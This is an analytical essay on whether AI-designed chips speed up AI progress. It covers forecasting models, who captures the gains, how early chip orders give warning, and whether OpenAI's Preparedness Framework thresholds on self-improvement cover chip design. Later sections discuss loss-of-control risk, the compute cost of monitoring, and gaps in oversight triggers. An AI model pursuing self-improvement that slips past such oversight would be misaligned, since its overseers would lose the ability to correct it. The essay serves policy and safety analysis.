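Published forecasting models differ widely in how they treat hardware. Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes the loop by having AI gradually take over research on chips and software. It tracks spending, chip efficiency and software separately. In his central case, going from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about three years and requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute for training.

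Three years is too short for better chips to contribute much. Suppose AI doubled the pace of chip progress on the first day and each improvement took two years to reach data centres in volume. Only one year's worth of extra progress would arrive in time, making chips 1.49 times as cost-effective as they would otherwise be. That is about 4% of the distance, measured in doublings, so without the loop the result would come roughly seven weeks later. If the same change took ten years, eight years' worth of extra progress would arrive and make chips 24 times as cost-effective, which is about a third of the distance. Davidson's full model could give different figures because it also lets spending respond to progress.

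GATE, a 2025 economic model from Epoch AI, focuses on that response. In the model, automation raises output, which encourages investors to buy more chips and fund more hardware and software research, and this leads to more automation. If chips stopped improving, investors would get less computation for their money and automation would slow. Buying more chips could make up some of the loss, but not all of it, because GATE makes rapid expansion expensive.

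The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecasting model in December 2025 that leaves out the hardware loop. In the model, AI speeds up only software research, and the growth of computing power is set in advance. Adding the loop would hardly affect the fastest scenarios, which end before a new chip could be manufactured, but it would speed up the slow ones.

The hardware loop matters most if the software loop turns out to be weak. If AI research accelerates within a year or two, it will run on chips designed mostly by people. If software progress slows, there will be time for several generations of AI-designed chips, which could determine whether progress picks up again.

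### Who gets the gains

When AI improves an AMD chip, every buyer can benefit, including OpenAI's competitors. How much they benefit depends on the price. If AMD made a chip 14% faster and charged 10% more for it, buyers would get less than 4% more performance per dollar and AMD would keep most of the gain.

OpenAI had its own reasons to help AMD. In October 2025, it agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if the companies meet certain targets. AMD now describes the partnership as "full-stack co-design", in which OpenAI helps shape future hardware around its models' needs. OpenAI could therefore gain as both a customer and a shareholder, and the chips may suit its models better than other companies' models.

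The gains from Jalapeño go to OpenAI alone. Richard Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs so many of the chips itself that he can't imagine when it would sell any. OpenAI also claims a "full-stack advantage" from designing its models, chips, memory and software together, which a company that buys standard chips can't fully copy.

In its June announcement, OpenAI described a "flywheel" in which efficient chips lead to better models, better products and more revenue, which pays for the next chips. This cycle would work even if people designed every circuit. It may also matter more than AI's skill at chip design, since the revenue buys more chips.

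A company that designs its own chips can save far more than 14%. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google pays its manufacturing partners little more than the cost of production, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. The comparison overstates Google's advantage because it leaves out what Google spends on design and what it charges cloud customers. But it suggests that AI could change the market most by making chip design cheap enough for more companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

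Anthropic may be one of them. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was looking to start its own chip-design effort, according to Axios, and The Information reports that it is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it benefits somewhat from Google's AI-made layouts. With its own chip, it could avoid paying a supplier's margin and have Claude help design the hardware Claude runs on.

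If Anthropic began in August 2026 and kept to the schedule OpenAI has planned for Jalapeño, its first chips would go into use in early 2029 and most of that generation would arrive by early 2030. Deciding now to design chips would therefore have little effect on the models Anthropic trains in the next two years.

In-house chips usually favour their owner, but the owner can share them. Google rents TPUs to cloud customers and has recently started selling them. Forethought's researchers expect the loops to differ in how widely their gains are shared. An acceleration in software alone could concentrate power in one company or country, because a developer can keep a better training method secret and use it at once. An acceleration that needed more factories would involve suppliers in many countries, and those suppliers could demand a share of the gains.

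### What outsiders can see in advance

Outsiders get more warning of a new chip than of a new training method. The foundry knew about Jalapeño roughly 13 months before its planned first use, and the public learned of it about six months before. A developer can install a better kernel within days without telling anyone.

Governments could use this delay. Very few companies can manufacture leading-edge chips, so a regulator could require them to report large orders to learn roughly how much computing power was coming. Faster design with AI wouldn't shorten this warning much, because most of the time saved comes before tape-out, when the foundry has nothing to report yet.

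A regulator could learn from a foundry's orders how many chips a company wants and how big they are, but not how much of the design came from AI or what the owner will do with the chips. A regulator who watched only new orders would also miss an acceleration in software that ran on chips already in data centres. Chip orders are therefore a good warning of growth in computing power but a poor one of sudden growth in capability.

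The Information quotes Anthropic's warning that models' unintended goals could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of ...". Each turn of the hardware loop takes years, so people have time to examine the models and designs before the next turn. They have much less time if models improve their successors through software.

More efficient chips could also help offset the computing needed for oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring increases computing use by about 20%. The industry's computing power, growing 2.5-fold a year, rises by that percentage in about ten weeks. A 14% improvement in every chip would offset most of the increase, provided the developer didn't use the gain for larger models instead.

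### Whether chip design counts as self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company responds when its models become capable of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three capabilities it tracks are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it has two thresholds for the last.

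| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Apply stricter security controls |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Either of two signs would show that a model had reached the framework's Critical level. One is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is a model that produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keeps this up for several months.

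Neither threshold mentions chip design or measures it directly, though designing a better AI chip could arguably count because the category covers a model's ability to accelerate AI research. A model could excel at chip design without being able to run a training experiment. If its chips did speed up research, the effect would appear years later, when OpenAI was testing a different model.

Better chips alone are also very unlikely to meet the fivefold test, which would require the best models to gain 70 ECI points a year instead of 14. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, performance per dollar would have to improve several thousandfold every year to supply the difference. No conversion is reliable over such a wide range, but the gap is too large for the exact figure to matter.

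Chip design probably wouldn't qualify as a tracked category of its own either. OpenAI requires the harm to be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Engineers had powerful design software in 2021, and the effects of a better chip arrive slowly. Leaving it out is reasonable on those criteria, but OpenAI could then make steady progress on the hardware loop without its safety rules requiring any response.

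Another criticism of the Critical threshold, made in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is that it would take effect too late. At five times the normal pace, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before several months had passed. The article says Anthropic used a twofold threshold instead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace would be close to that threshold but far below OpenAI's.

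The article also criticizes OpenAI for never defining "generational improvement" precisely, and for having no outside evaluators for self-improvement, the only tracked category without them in the GPT-5.5 safety report. It proposes that OpenAI halt development when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two months. This test would count progress from both better chips and better software, because it measures only what the finished model can do. But evaluators would need many two-month tasks and reliable estimates of how long they take people, which would be expensive.

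OpenAI says that "fully autonomous" self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company wants international standards for the evidence and safeguards that developers must provide.

A model that reaches a Critical threshold can still be sold with safeguards. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company was already rewriting the framework, and the new version could settle whether a model that designs its successors' chips counts as improving itself.
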